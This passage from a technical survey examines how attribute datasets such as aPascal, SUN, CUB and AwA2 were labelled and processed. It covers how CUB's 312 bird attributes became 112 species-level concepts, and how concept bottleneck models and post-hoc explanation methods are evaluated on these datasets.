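Kovashka and Grauman then grouped workers who seemed to respond to the same visual cues and trained a classifier for each group. These classifiers predicted people's answers on new images more accurately than a single classifier trained for everyone. So at least part of the disagreement about such words is consistent, and a majority vote discards it. The result is weaker evidence about words like "brick" or "snow", because the researchers deliberately chose attributes that seemed open to interpretation.

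### How far the true attributes identify the class

When Farhadi and colleagues got only 74% of aPascal's classes right from the workers' attribute labels, they used a naive Bayes classifier. It chooses the class

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{y}\; p(y)\prod_{m=1}^{64} p(a_m \mid y),$$

where $p(y)$ is how common the class is and $p(a_m \mid y)$ is how often objects of that class have the observed value of attribute $m$.

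The 74% is a concept-only accuracy, a measure researchers have more recently calculated for the bird labels too. It isn't a strict upper limit for aPascal, because naive Bayes treats attributes as independent within a class, even though a car with a visible door, for example, is more likely to have a visible window. A classifier that accounts for such correlations might do better, though not on the cats and dogs that share every named attribute.

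The 74% figure is also less impressive for 20 classes because more than 5,000 of the roughly 12,000 objects are people. A program that always answered "person" would be right about 40% of the time. When Farhadi and colleagues recognised objects from ordinary image features, they got 58.5% right overall but only 35.5% when they averaged over the classes. They don't give a class average for the 74%.

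Scenes are harder to classify. With ten training images per category, Patterson and colleagues got about 25% accuracy from the true SUN attributes, compared with 15% from their best single type of image feature. Some SUN categories are very similar, such as needleleaf forest and broadleaf forest, and the researchers estimate that accurate classification would take several hundred attributes.

Zero-shot learning researchers often merge image-level labels back into one description per class. *A Meta-Learning Framework for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2019) and *Towards Zero-Shot Learning with Fewer Seen Class Examples* (2020) both average the labels of all the SUN images in a category into one attribute vector. If eight of 20 canyon images have "running water", every canyon image gets the value 0.4, whether or not it shows running water. This suits a task that needs one description per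 class. However, when Patterson and colleagues described each category by a single averaged vector of predicted attributes, they found this "quite lossy", and accuracy was much lower than with separate images.

### Always answering "absent"

Only 8% of SUN's labels are positive, so a program that marks every attribute "absent" without using the images is right about 92% of the time. Concept accuracy, the usual score for the concepts in a bottleneck model, is the share of labels predicted correctly, so a score of 92% on SUN would be no evidence that a model had learned anything.

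Accuracy can do little to distinguish detectors, as a made-up example with 1,000 image-attribute pairs shows. Of these pairs, 80 are positive. The detector in the table finds 60 of the 80 and wrongly marks 60 negative pairs as positive.

| Measure | Always "absent" | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Recall: share of present attributes found | 0% | 75% |
| Precision: share of "present" answers that are right | undefined | 50% |
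| Balanced accuracy: average of the accuracies on present and absent attributes | 50% | 84% |

Researchers can also score how well a classifier ranks the images, which doesn't require a cut-off between "present" and "absent". Farhadi and colleagues used one such measure, the area under the ROC curve, mainly because it doesn't depend on how common an attribute is. This area is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the attribute a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. A program that gives every image the same score gets 0.5, however rare the attribute is. On aPascal, their classifiers reached 0.834.

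Patterson and colleagues used average precision. To calculate it, one sorts the images by score, notes the precision at each image that has the attribute, and averages these values. A random order gives a result close to the attribute's frequency, so a value of 0.3 would be poor for an attribute present in a third of the images but good for one present in 1%.

They therefore ran two tests. In one, half the test images had the attribute, so they could compare how hard different attributes are to recognise. In the other, they kept the natural frequencies, so "natural" had thousands of positive examples and "smoke" had barely 100. Average precision in the second test was 0.44 for functions, 0.51 for materials, 0.50 for surface properties and 0.62 for spatial layout.

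The problem grows as attribute lists get longer. *COCO Attributes* (Patterson and Hays, 2016) used 196 attributes for people, animals, vehicles and food, and found an average of 9.35 present per object, so always answering "absent" would be about 95% accurate. The paper instead reports average precision, which was 0.35 for its best network and 0.08 for chance.

Rare attributes also inflate agreement between annotators. If two people each mark an attribute as present in 8% of cases at random, they will agree on $0.08^2 + 0.92^2$, or 85%, of their answers. That is slightly higher than the agreement among the workers or among the authors on aPascal. Farhadi and colleagues don't report how often their attributes are present, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 84% agreement is due to chance.

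## How did the bird attributes become 112 species-level concepts?

Like the SUN workers, the CUB workers labelled each photograph individually. But most concept models train on labels that Koh and colleagues derived from those answers in 2020. They took a majority vote on each attribute within each species, dropped 200 of the 312 attributes, and gave every image of a species the same labels for the remaining 112.

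### The birds and the questions

Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010) released the first of CUB's two versions in *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200*. It has 6,033 photographs of 200 mostly North American species, according to Airctic's *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200 Dataset*. They wanted to study fine-grained recognition. According to the paper's abstract, this isn't possible with PASCAL VOC, whose categories are as broad as "cow" and "bus". Each photograph came with a box around the bird, a rough outline and attribute labels. Published examples from this version show three workers' answers to each question, and the workers don't always agree. For one bird, one worker chose buff legs and two chose black.

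In 2011 Wah and colleagues roughly doubled the number of photographs and added the part locations. They took the species names from an online field guide and the 28 questions about each bird from an online tool for identifying species. PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, part of a software library for concept models, lists all 312 possible answers. Sixteen of the questions are about the colour of the bird or one of its parts, and they account for 239 of the 312 attributes. The rest concern patterns, shapes, size and the length of the bill.

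Wah and colleagues describe all the attributes as visual, so CUB has nothing like "timid" or "smelly" from AwA. But some of the answers are better suited to watching a live bird than to looking at a photograph. The sizes are in inches, with "small" meaning 5 to 9 inches, and a picture of a bird against the sky gives no scale. Other answers use birdwatchers' vocabulary, such as "malar" for a marking beside the throat and "rufous" for reddish brown, although the workers weren't birding experts, as Koh and colleagues note.

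### One worker per attribute, five per body part

Wah and colleagues collected the part locations more carefully than the attributes. Five workers marked each of the 15 body parts in each photograph, and the researchers used the median of the five positions. The spread of the clicks also measures how precisely people can do the task. Wah and colleagues reported their program's errors in standard deviations of the workers' clicks, a scale on which an average worker is off by 1 and the program was off by 2.47.

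The attribute labels can't be checked this way because each comes from a single worker. If a worker marks a crow's belly as brown, there is no second answer to show whether the crow was unusual, the light was warm or the worker made a mistake. Using five workers per photograph would have required about 1.65 million answers instead of 330,000, which probably explains the decision to use one.

The tests that Wah and colleagues proposed for the dataset don't use the attributes either. In one, a program has to locate the body parts, and in the other two it has to name the species, with or without the true part locations. Their program named the species correctly in 10.3% of uncropped photographs, or 17.3% when it was given the part locations. A test of attribute prediction might have drawn attention to unreliable labels early.

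The certainty score gives some information about reliability. Another version of the loader in PyTorch Concepts lists the four levels as "not visible", "guessing", "probably" and "definitely". A worker who leaves "black legs" unmarked can thus indicate whether the legs were another colour or out of sight, which an unmarked attribute in aPascal doesn't show. But the score is the worker's own judgement, and someone who confuses rufous with red may be quite certain of the wrong answer.

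### What the released files contain

The dataset comes with two descriptions of the birds' attributes. The first is a long list of the workers' answers. According to the readme by Wah and colleagues, each line has an image number, an attribute number, a 1 or 0 for present or absent, a certainty score and the time the worker spent in seconds. A line for the crow behind the leaves might contain the number for "black legs", a 0, the code for "not visible" and a time of eight seconds. With one worker per photograph, 312 attributes for 11,788 photographs make about 3.7 million such lines. (The readme gives the number of attributes as 322 in one place, evidently a slip, since its own description of the other file has 312 columns.)

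The second description is a table with one row per species and one column per attribute. Each value is the percentage of the time that people thought the attribute was present in that species. According to the readme, the table is "in a similar format" to the one in AwA, so researchers could use it for the same kind of zero-shot experiment.

The two tables look alike, but the AwA ratings describe what people believe about elephants in general, for example, while the CUB percentages summarise answers about particular photographs. A value of 60 for "black belly" could mean that 60% of the birds had black bellies, or that all of them had dark bellies, which 60% of the workers called black and the others called brown or grey. The table doesn't distinguish between these cases, but it does show that the answers differed, and a researcher can check the individual answers to find out why.

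### From 312 attributes to 112

Koh and colleagues processed the labels because they considered individual workers' answers too noisy. In their example, some workers describe a species' belly as red and others as rufous. For their knee X-ray dataset, they kept the findings for each image, so two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different concept labels. A CBM therefore doesn't need class-level labels, and Koh and colleagues chose to use them for CUB specifically.

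The processing has three steps. The first is a vote within each species. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the worker marked attribute $j$ as present in photograph $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $n_s$ be the number of photographs of species $s$ that take part in the vote. The species gets the value

$$v_{sj} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{1}{n_s}\displaystyle\sum_{i \in s} a_{ij} > \dfrac{1}{2}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

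Next, Koh and colleagues remove rare attributes. They keep attribute $j$ only if at least ten of the 200 species have it after the vote:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{200} v_{sj} \ge 10.$$

This leaves 112 attributes. Finally, every photograph gets the values of its species, so $c_j^{(i)} = v_{s(i),j}$, where $s(i)$ is the species in photograph $i$. This produces more than 1.3 million image-concept labels, all copied from the 22,400 values in a table of 200 species and 112 attributes.

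The vote removes most random mistakes. Suppose all birds of a species have black wings, 30 workers each look at one photograph, and each has a 20% chance of leaving "black wings" unmarked. The vote gives the wrong result only if at least 15 of them make this mistake, which happens about once in 4,000 cases if the mistakes are independent.

Majority voting works less well if workers use different words for the same colour. If four of ten workers call a belly red, four call it rufous and two call it orange, no colour has a majority, so the species ends up with no belly colour. The vote also treats a mistake the same way as a real difference between two birds. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, with exceptions where a body part is hidden or birds of the same species differ by sex or age, but consider it mostly true for CUB.

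Koh and colleagues don't specify in their appendix whether a "not visible" answer counts as a vote for "absent". They say they used the visibility information in their intervention experiments but not in training, without explaining how they treated it when they prepared the labels. This choice can decide the species-level labels for legs, which are often behind a branch or under water.

### Ten photographs of one species

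The red-winged blackbird, one of the 200 species, illustrates the processing. Males are black with a red patch on the wing, while females are brown with stripes on the breast. In this made-up example, workers label ten photographs, six of males and four of females, and describe the plumage correctly. The legs are visible in only four photographs, and three workers call them black while one, looking at a female, calls them grey. The table follows five attributes through the three steps.

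| Attribute | Marked present | Result of the vote | Among the 112? | Effect of copying the result to all ten photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black belly | 6 of 10 | present | yes | wrong for the 4 females |
| Brown belly | 4 of 10 | absent | yes | wrong for the 4 females |
| Striped breast | 4 of 10 | absent | yes | wrong for the 4 females |
| Red wing | 6 of 10 | present | no | no label, although 6 birds have the red patch |
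| Black legs, if hidden legs don't count | 3 of 4 | present | yes | contradicts 1 worker, and 6 photographs show no legs |
| Black legs, if hidden legs count as "absent" | 3 of 10 | absent | yes | contradicts 3 workers, and 6 photographs show no legs |

The vote removes the difference between the sexes. Workers recorded brown bellies and striped breasts, but the processed labels give all ten birds male plumage. The red patch that gives the species its name remains after the vote, but it is then removed because too few other species have red wings.

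The processing also adds information that nobody reported. Four brown females are now labelled as having black bellies. If hidden legs don't count in the vote, six photographs without visible legs, like the one of the crow behind the leaves, are labelled "black legs".

When a model is scored against these labels, predicting a brown belly and a striped breast for a female red-winged blackbird counts as two mistakes, and failing to predict a black belly counts as a third. To get a perfect score, the model has to recognise the brown bird's species and then predict the male's colours. Training on these labels rewards the same behaviour.

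If the photos had shown four males and six females, the vote would have labelled the whole species brown and striped. The label so depends on which birds people photograph and upload to Flickr. If photographers prefer colourful males, as seems likely, the "typical" bird in the processed dataset is male more often than a bird in the wild is.

### The colours that disappeared

The ten-species rule removes some of the most noticeable features of birds. The table shows what remains of nine of the questions, based on the list in PyTorch Concepts.

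| Question | Possible answers | Answers kept | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belly colour | 15 | 6 | brown, grey, yellow, black, white, buff |
| Crown colour | 15 | 6 | blue, brown, grey, yellow, black, white |
| Leg colour | 15 | 3 | grey, black, buff |
| Eye colour | 14 | 1 | black |
| Pattern on the head | 11 | 2 | eyebrow, plain |
| Tail shape | 6 | 1 | notched |
| Body shape | 14 | 2 | duck-like, perching-like |
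| Size | 5 | 3 | very small, small, medium |
| Wing pattern | 4 | 4 | solid, spotted, striped, multi-coloured |

Every question still has at least one answer among the 112, but eight of the 15 colours no longer appear for any part of the body: red, orange, pink, purple, green, olive, rufous and iridescent. Blue remains only for the forehead and the crown, so the "blue wing" that someone corrects in the earlier example of the crow and the jay is among the original 312 attributes but not the 112. The red and rufous bellies that Koh and colleagues use to explain why a vote is needed are also missing.

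A CBM trained on the 112 concepts therefore has no concept to indicate that a cardinal or a scarlet tanager is red. It can still identify the species if the remaining concepts, such as bill shape and wing colour, distinguish it, but the explanation will omit the feature that most people would mention first. The concepts also omit the features that several other birds are named after, including the legs of the red-legged kittiwake and the eyes of the red-eyed and white-eyed vireos.

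Koh and colleagues removed rare attributes because a concept with few positive examples is hard to learn, and they had found on the knee X-rays that such concepts even made the grading less accurate. An attribute found in only one species would also be little more than another name for that species. But the threshold of ten is strict. It excludes the body shape "gull-like", although eight of the species have "gull" in their names.

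The vote and the threshold can also combine to remove an attribute that isn't rare. Many of the vireos, warblers and flycatchers in CUB look olive to a birdwatcher, but workers without that training may have called them green, yellow, brown or grey, so that "olive" won the vote in too few species. If so, the wording caused the loss, and a list with fewer colour names might have preserved the attribute.

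### The processed labels as the default

Many researchers use the 112 concepts without repeating these steps, because software libraries supply them. The loader in PyTorch Concepts downloads processed files, which it credits to Koh and colleagues, from the code repository for concept embedding models (CEMs). CEMs are a variant of the CBM that pass the class predictor a learned vector for each concept rather than one number. The folder's name, "class_attr_data_10", presumably refers to class-level attributes and the threshold of ten species.

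The loader also downloads the original dataset, including the workers' individual answers, but uses only the processed labels to build the list of concepts. A researcher who wants instance-level labels has to write additional code. The loader then adds the species to the end of the list as a 113th entry. Anyone who passes the list to a classifier has to remove this entry first, or the classifier will receive the correct species as an input.

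The other version of the loader in PyTorch Concepts uses uncertain labels only if the researcher turns that option on. Another setting draws labels at random, with a probability of 0.5 for "not visible" and "guessing", 0.75 for "probably" and 1 for "definitely". According to a comment in the code, the program should reverse the probability if the attribute is absent, but the default values are the same for present and absent attributes. With these defaults, "definitely absent" would always become "present", so a researcher would need to correct them before using the setting.

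Defaults like these help researchers compare models, because everyone trains and tests on the same concepts. They also let researchers report concept accuracy on CUB without having decided that a female blackbird should count as black. Researchers have since found that the processed labels often differ from the workers' answers.

### Test photographs that may also be in ImageNet

Caltech's dataset page warns that some CUB photographs are also in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may have already trained on some of the CUB test photographs. Caltech gives the same warning about networks pretrained on Flickr pictures, but doesn't give the number of photographs affected.

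Caltech's warning concerns the photographs themselves, rather than the overlapping classes that Xian and colleagues found in zero-shot learning. It therefore also applies to ordinary tests, in which the model should be trained on all 200 species but not on the test photographs.

Koh and colleagues took Inception-v3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further on CUB. ImageNet has none of CUB's attribute labels, so the pretraining can't have directly taught the network that a bird in a test photograph has a black belly, but it may have made some of these photographs easier to classify. Because the processed labels follow entirely from the species, any help in recognising the species can raise concept accuracy as well as task accuracy.

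The overlap matters less if researchers compare two models that start from the same pretrained network, since both have the same advantage. It matters more if the networks were pretrained on different collections, because one collection may include more of the test photographs than the other. Researchers could check the effect by removing the duplicates from the test set and scoring the models again, if they have access to the pretraining images.

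## Which concept-based methods were tested on these datasets, and on what tasks?

Researchers have used CUB and AwA2 mainly to test concept bottleneck models, usually by having them identify the species or kind of animal in a photograph. Koh and colleagues began this pattern with the experiment for which they prepared the 112 bird concepts. Other researchers use labelled images to explain models that are already trained, and the explanation can change a great deal depending on which images they choose.

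### From attribute classifiers to concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues count a 2009 face-recognition system and Lampert and colleagues' work on AwA as early bottleneck models. End-to-end neural networks, which predict the class directly from pixels, soon became more accurate. Bottleneck models were then used mostly for tasks with few or no training images per class, and many researchers came to believe that using concepts to explain predictions made models less accurate.

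By 2018, other teams had begun to put a layer of concepts into deep networks for specific tasks, such as diagnosing eye disease or answering questions about a picture. Koh and colleagues offered a general method, which resizes one layer of an ordinary image network to one unit per concept and adds a loss term that penalises differences between each unit and its concept's label.

Koh and colleagues tested the method on ordinary classification, where the training images include every class. Unlike a zero-shot program, a network trained on photographs of all 200 bird species can do without attributes. Koh and colleagues used them because they wanted concepts that a person could read and correct.

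### Three ways to train the two halves

In independent training, the concept predictor $g$ and the class predictor $f$ each learn from the dataset's labels:

$$\hat{g} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g} \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{f} \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big).$$

In sequential training, $g$ learns in the same way, but $f$ then learns from the concepts that $g$ predicts:

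$$\hat{f} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{f} \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big).$$

Suppose $g$ often mistakes white bellies for grey ones. Sequential training lets $f$ learn to give a predicted grey belly less weight, but independent training doesn't, because it trains $f$ only on the dataset's labels.

In joint training, $g$ can also adjust its concept scores to make the species easier to predict. Joint training approaches standard training as the weight $\lambda$ on the concept losses approaches zero, and sequential training as $\lambda$ becomes very large. For CUB, Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.01$, which gave the best task accuracy among the models that kept a high concept accuracy. Because the formula adds up 112 concept losses, their combined weight is 1.12, compared with 1 for the class loss.

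Class-level labels make independent training on CUB rather artificial. $f$ learns from at most 200 different concept lists, one per species, no matter how many photographs there are. At test time it receives predicted lists, which contain about four errors on average.

### Results for birds and knees

Koh and colleagues compared the three versions with a standard network, which learns without concept labels. They also trained a multitask network, which predicts the concepts as a side task but doesn't use them to predict the class. The table gives errors on test images. The error is the share of wrong predictions for birds and the root mean square error for the knee X-rays, where the arthritis grade runs from 0 to 3.

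| Model | Bird species | Bird concepts | Knee grade | Knee concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint CBM | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |
| Multitask network | 0.162 | – | 0.425 | – |

The probe is a simple linear classifier that predicts each concept from the standard network's internal values.

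Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck models comparable in accuracy to the standard network. On CUB this is reasonable for the joint model, which gets about 140 more of the 5,794 test photographs wrong, but generous for the independent model, which gets nearly 380 more wrong. The multitask network has the lowest error, so the concept labels helped with recognising birds, but only when the class prediction didn't have to pass through the concepts.

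A concept error of 0.034 means that a model gets about four of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph. Koh and colleagues also report an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.92 for the bottleneck models. If we treat these averages as coming from a single pool of labels, they imply that roughly a fifth of the labels are positive. A model that always answered "absent" would then have an error of about 0.2, so the bottleneck models clearly learned to predict the labels.

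On the knee dataset, the sequential and joint models predicted grades with less error than the standard network, and the sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. On CUB, the independent and sequential models were less accurate than the standard network regardless of the amount of training data.

The labels may explain part of this difference. Radiologists rated ten findings on each of the 36,369 X-rays, so the concepts contain information about an individual knee that its grade doesn't. On CUB, the 112 labels follow from the species and add nothing about the individual bird. They do record which species resemble each other, which may be what helped the multitask network. This explanation is an inference, and the two tasks also differ in other ways. Radiologists use the same findings to assign the arthritis grade, so the knee concepts come close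 to defining the answer.

### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

A bird classifier can learn the habitat instead of the bird, for example by associating gulls with water. To test whether a bottleneck reduces this problem, Koh and colleagues made a version of CUB called TravelingBirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. They assigned each species its own randomly chosen kind of place for the training images, then shuffled the assignments for the test images, so all the robins might appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in testing.

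| Model | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.627 | – |
| Joint CBM | 0.482 | 0.069 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.496 | 0.072 |
| Independent CBM | 0.482 | 0.072 |

All the bottleneck models did better than the standard network but still misidentified nearly half of the birds. Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to shared concepts. A background such as a forest path may identify one species in the training images, but a concept such as "black wing" applies to many species and appears against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor clue to it.

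How the labels were prepared probably contributed to this result. Each of the 112 concepts belongs to at least ten species, so it appears with several backgrounds. A concept found in only one species would have had a single background in training, and the network could have learned the background instead. Koh and colleagues describe the test as a toy experiment and don't expect every set of concepts to make a model more robust.

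TravelingBirds also leaves the bird intact. A model that infers the colour of hidden legs from the shape of the head can do this just as well on any background, so the test doesn't show whether a prediction depends on the right body part.

### Datasets in later papers

Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed more than 100 papers on CBMs, two from 2020 and 50 from 2025. In an earlier survey, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) reviewed methods from 2017 to July 2023 and listed the datasets with defined concepts that each method used. In their list, 17 methods used CUB, four used the face collection CelebA, three used AwA or AwA2, and one used the knee X-rays. The list doesn't include the attributes of aPascal/aYahoo or SUN.

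The figure for CUB overstates how often researchers used the bird attributes. The 17 methods include prototype networks, which compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, and two methods that get their concepts from a language model. Both kinds needed only CUB's photographs and species names.

Papers that do use the attributes often add another dataset for a particular purpose. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), which introduced CEMs, treats CUB's 112 concepts as a complete description of the species and uses CelebA to test an incomplete one. It defines 256 classes from eight yes-or-no facial attributes but supplies only six of them as concepts. Each combination of six values fits four classes, so even a CBM with perfect yes-or-no predictions could not distinguish among those four.

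*Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds images of blood cells and skin lesions. *Are They the Same Picture?* (2024) uses CUB for image retrieval as well as classification. Its retrieval model trains on only the first 100 species, so the other species are unseen, as in zero-shot learning.

Two papers study incorrect concept labels. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds labeling errors on purpose, and *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) looks for a training method that tolerates them. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a benchmark paper with nearly the same title as the survey, uses CUB's part locations to check where in the image a concept score comes from.

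*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) also tests on arithmetic word problems, in which the concepts are the numbers in a formula. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) is one of the few papers that also test on aPascal/aYahoo.

The table compares these papers with the original CBM paper and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. All ten use CUB with class-level labels for the 112 concepts from the species vote. The selection favours recent papers and a variety of tests, so it doesn't show how common each dataset is.

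| Paper | Year | Other datasets | Their labels are per | What the paper tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | 2020 | Knee X-rays | image | Task and concept error, interventions, changed backgrounds |
| *Concept Embedding Models* | 2022 | CelebA | image | Classification with complete and incomplete concept lists |
| *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* | 2024 | AwA2, blood cells, skin lesions | class (AwA2), image (others) | Classification with few concept labels |
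| *Are They the Same Picture?* | 2024 | CelebA | image | Classification and image retrieval |
| *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* | 2025 | AwA2 | class | Effect of added label errors |
| *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* | 2025 | AwA2, CelebA | class (AwA2), image (CelebA) | Training with wrong labels |
| *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* | 2025 | – | – | Location of concepts in the image |
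| *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* | 2026 | AwA2, aPascal/aYahoo | class (AwA2), object (aPascal/aYahoo) | Limiting the information in concepts |
| *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* | 2026 | AwA2, word problems | class (AwA2), problem (word problems) | Complete and reduced lists, numerical concepts |
| *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* | 2026 | AwA2 | class | Complete and reduced lists |

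Knab and colleagues find that CBM papers mostly report task accuracy, the quality of concept predictions and the effect of interventions, and that few examine how these metrics are related.

### Different tests under the same name

Results reported "on CUB" may come from different tests. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) uses all 312 attributes because of concerns about the fairness of selecting a subset, and *LogicCBMs* (2025) also uses 312. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses only 15 concepts, chosen by frequency. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021) reports 6,033 photographs, the size of the 2010 version of CUB.

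Papers also differ in how they divide AwA2 into training and test images. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* trains on 60% of the images, *Addressing Concept Mislabeling* on 70% and *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* on 80%. A CBM normally trains on photographs of all 50 animals, so these splits differ from the zero-shot splits for which AwA2 is known. A difference of a point or two between accuracies from separate papers therefore means little unless someone has run both models on the same split.

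Some papers also describe the labels inaccurately. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) contrasts CUB's instance-level concepts with AwA2's class-level ones, but it processes CUB as Koh and colleagues did, which makes CUB's concepts class-level too. *LogicCBMs* calls CUB's attributes "expert-annotated", and *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) credits aPascal's labels to human experts. Mechanical Turk workers annotated both datasets, so these descriptions make the labels sound more reliable than they are.

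### Why CUB and AwA2 rather than aPascal and SUN

Poeta and colleagues attribute CUB's popularity to its extensive concept annotations. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* chooses CUB because it is a recognised dataset for comparing concept-based methods, and repeats the species vote so that its results are reproducible. Once many results exist for one version of a dataset, researchers with a new method have little incentive to choose another.

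The same paper uses aPascal/aYahoo only as a proof of concept. *LogicCBMs* includes SUN but reports 539 classes rather than the original 717.

How the labels vary within a class probably also matters, although this is an inference. In the original experiments, the true attributes were enough to identify only 74% of the objects in aPascal and about 25% of the scenes in SUN. A bottleneck that passes on only yes-or-no attributes would therefore tend to compare poorly with a standard network. When all images in a class have the same labels, perfect concept predictions identify the class as long as no two classes have the same list of attributes. This makes CUB and AwA2 favourable datasets for showing that a bottleneck loses little accuracy.

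### Explaining a finished model with other images

Post-hoc methods explain a model that was not trained on concept labels. A researcher runs the trained model on a separate set of labelled images, called a probe dataset, and looks for connections between the labels and the model's behaviour. The labels supply the concepts used in the explanation.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how changing the probe dataset affects explanations of the same model. The model sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained it once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 images from Pascal, which belongs to the same family of photographs as aPascal. The concepts in both datasets are objects and parts, such as "chair", rather than attributes, such as "shiny".

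One method predicts the model's output from the concept labels and uses the concepts with the largest weights as the explanation. For an ice hockey arena, the explanation was "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k's labels, and "plaything" and "road" with Pascal's.

A second method, NetDissect, names individual units of the network after the concepts that activate them most strongly. Of 123 units, 60 got very different names from the two datasets. One was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

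The researchers also used TCAV, which represents each concept as a direction in the network's internal feature space. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity over 32 concepts was only about 0.08 (0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in a table). Yet the directions detected their concepts well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal.

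Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is that the datasets' images contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The direction for a concept may also pick up whatever appears alongside it in one dataset, as the aPascal "wheel" classifier picked up metal. The low similarity is weaker evidence than the changed names, because a network with many features can have several quite different directions that all detect chairs. The study covers only one scene classifier, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for other models.

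The researchers recommend probe images that resemble the model's training images. But they note that few large datasets have concept labels, so researchers have to use CUB or Broden, a collection that contains ADE20k and Pascal.

When researchers use CUB to explain a bird classifier, the probe and training images come from the same source, so there is less mismatch between them. CUB's labels can also serve as a reference for scoring explanations. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) scores an explanation by its distance from one computed with the true concept annotations.

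aPascal has a small role in this kind of work. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* uses its 64 attributes to compare ways of measuring a concept's importance. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the model predicts a certain class for image $x$, and $c(x)$ be 1 if the image has the concept. Two of the measures are

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x) \mid h(x)=1] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x)=1].$$

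The left value is the share of images predicted as a given class, such as "cat", that have the concept. The right value is the share of images with the concept that the model predicts as that class. For "cat", the concept "furry" would have a high left value, since nearly all cats are furry, but a lower right value, since dogs and sheep are furry too.

### Are the concepts easier to learn than the class?

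An explanation such as "this is a crow because it has black wings" suggests that black wings are easier to recognise than crows. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption with normalised average precision, which compares concepts and classes as if they were equally rare. The median was 2.3% for the CUB concepts and 65.9% for the species.

This seems to conflict with the concept accuracy of about 97% that Koh and colleagues report. Part of the gap comes from how the score is calculated. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the birds with black wings and wrongly reports black wings for 5% of the others. If a fifth of all birds have black wings, 80% of its reports are correct. The normalisation assumes that only one bird in 200 has them, in which case about 7% of the reports would be correct.

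The models also differ. Koh and colleagues trained a whole network on the concepts, while Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to features from a network pretrained on ImageNet and took the species scores from the fully trained model they were studying. This gave the species an advantage over the concepts. The result is therefore good evidence that CUB's concepts aren't simple features that every image network has, but it doesn't show that a network can't learn them.

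### What became routine and what researchers rarely test

The shared datasets have made certain conditions normal. The claims below about their influence are partly inference, since researchers might have made some of the same choices with other data.

Most CBM papers on CUB start with a fixed list of visual yes-or-no concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) turns the list into phrases such as "dagger beak", so that different kinds of models can share one vocabulary with known correct values. A fixed list makes comparison easier, but researchers no longer have to decide which concepts a task needs. It also gives them little reason to study graded concepts, such as the severity of a bone spur.

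The concept lists are also usually close to complete. Knab and colleagues point out that, in practice, people rarely know all the relevant concepts in advance. The reduced version of CUB in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* is closer to that situation because it keeps only seven of the 28 questions: bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, tail pattern, breast colour and wing shape.

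Knab and colleagues warn that many papers compare accuracies without considering how many concepts each model uses. This favours models with long concept lists, which people find harder to use.

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this difficulty by asking 125 Mechanical Turk participants to mark the concepts they saw in pictures of scenes. Participants found 71.7% of the concepts present when they had eight to check, but only 56.8% when they had 32. They then used the explanations to guess which of four classes the model had predicted. Concepts helped little, as participants were right about 64% of the time with them and 60% with example pictures alone. Only 6% preferred explanations with 64 concepts, the largest number offered, which is still far fewer than CUB's 112.

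Human evaluations are uncommon for bottleneck models. Poeta and colleagues found them for half of the post-hoc methods but only a quarter of the methods that build concepts into the model. According to Knab and colleagues, existing studies often test whether concept names are meaningful, but seldom test whether people can use an explanation to make a decision or find a fault in the model.

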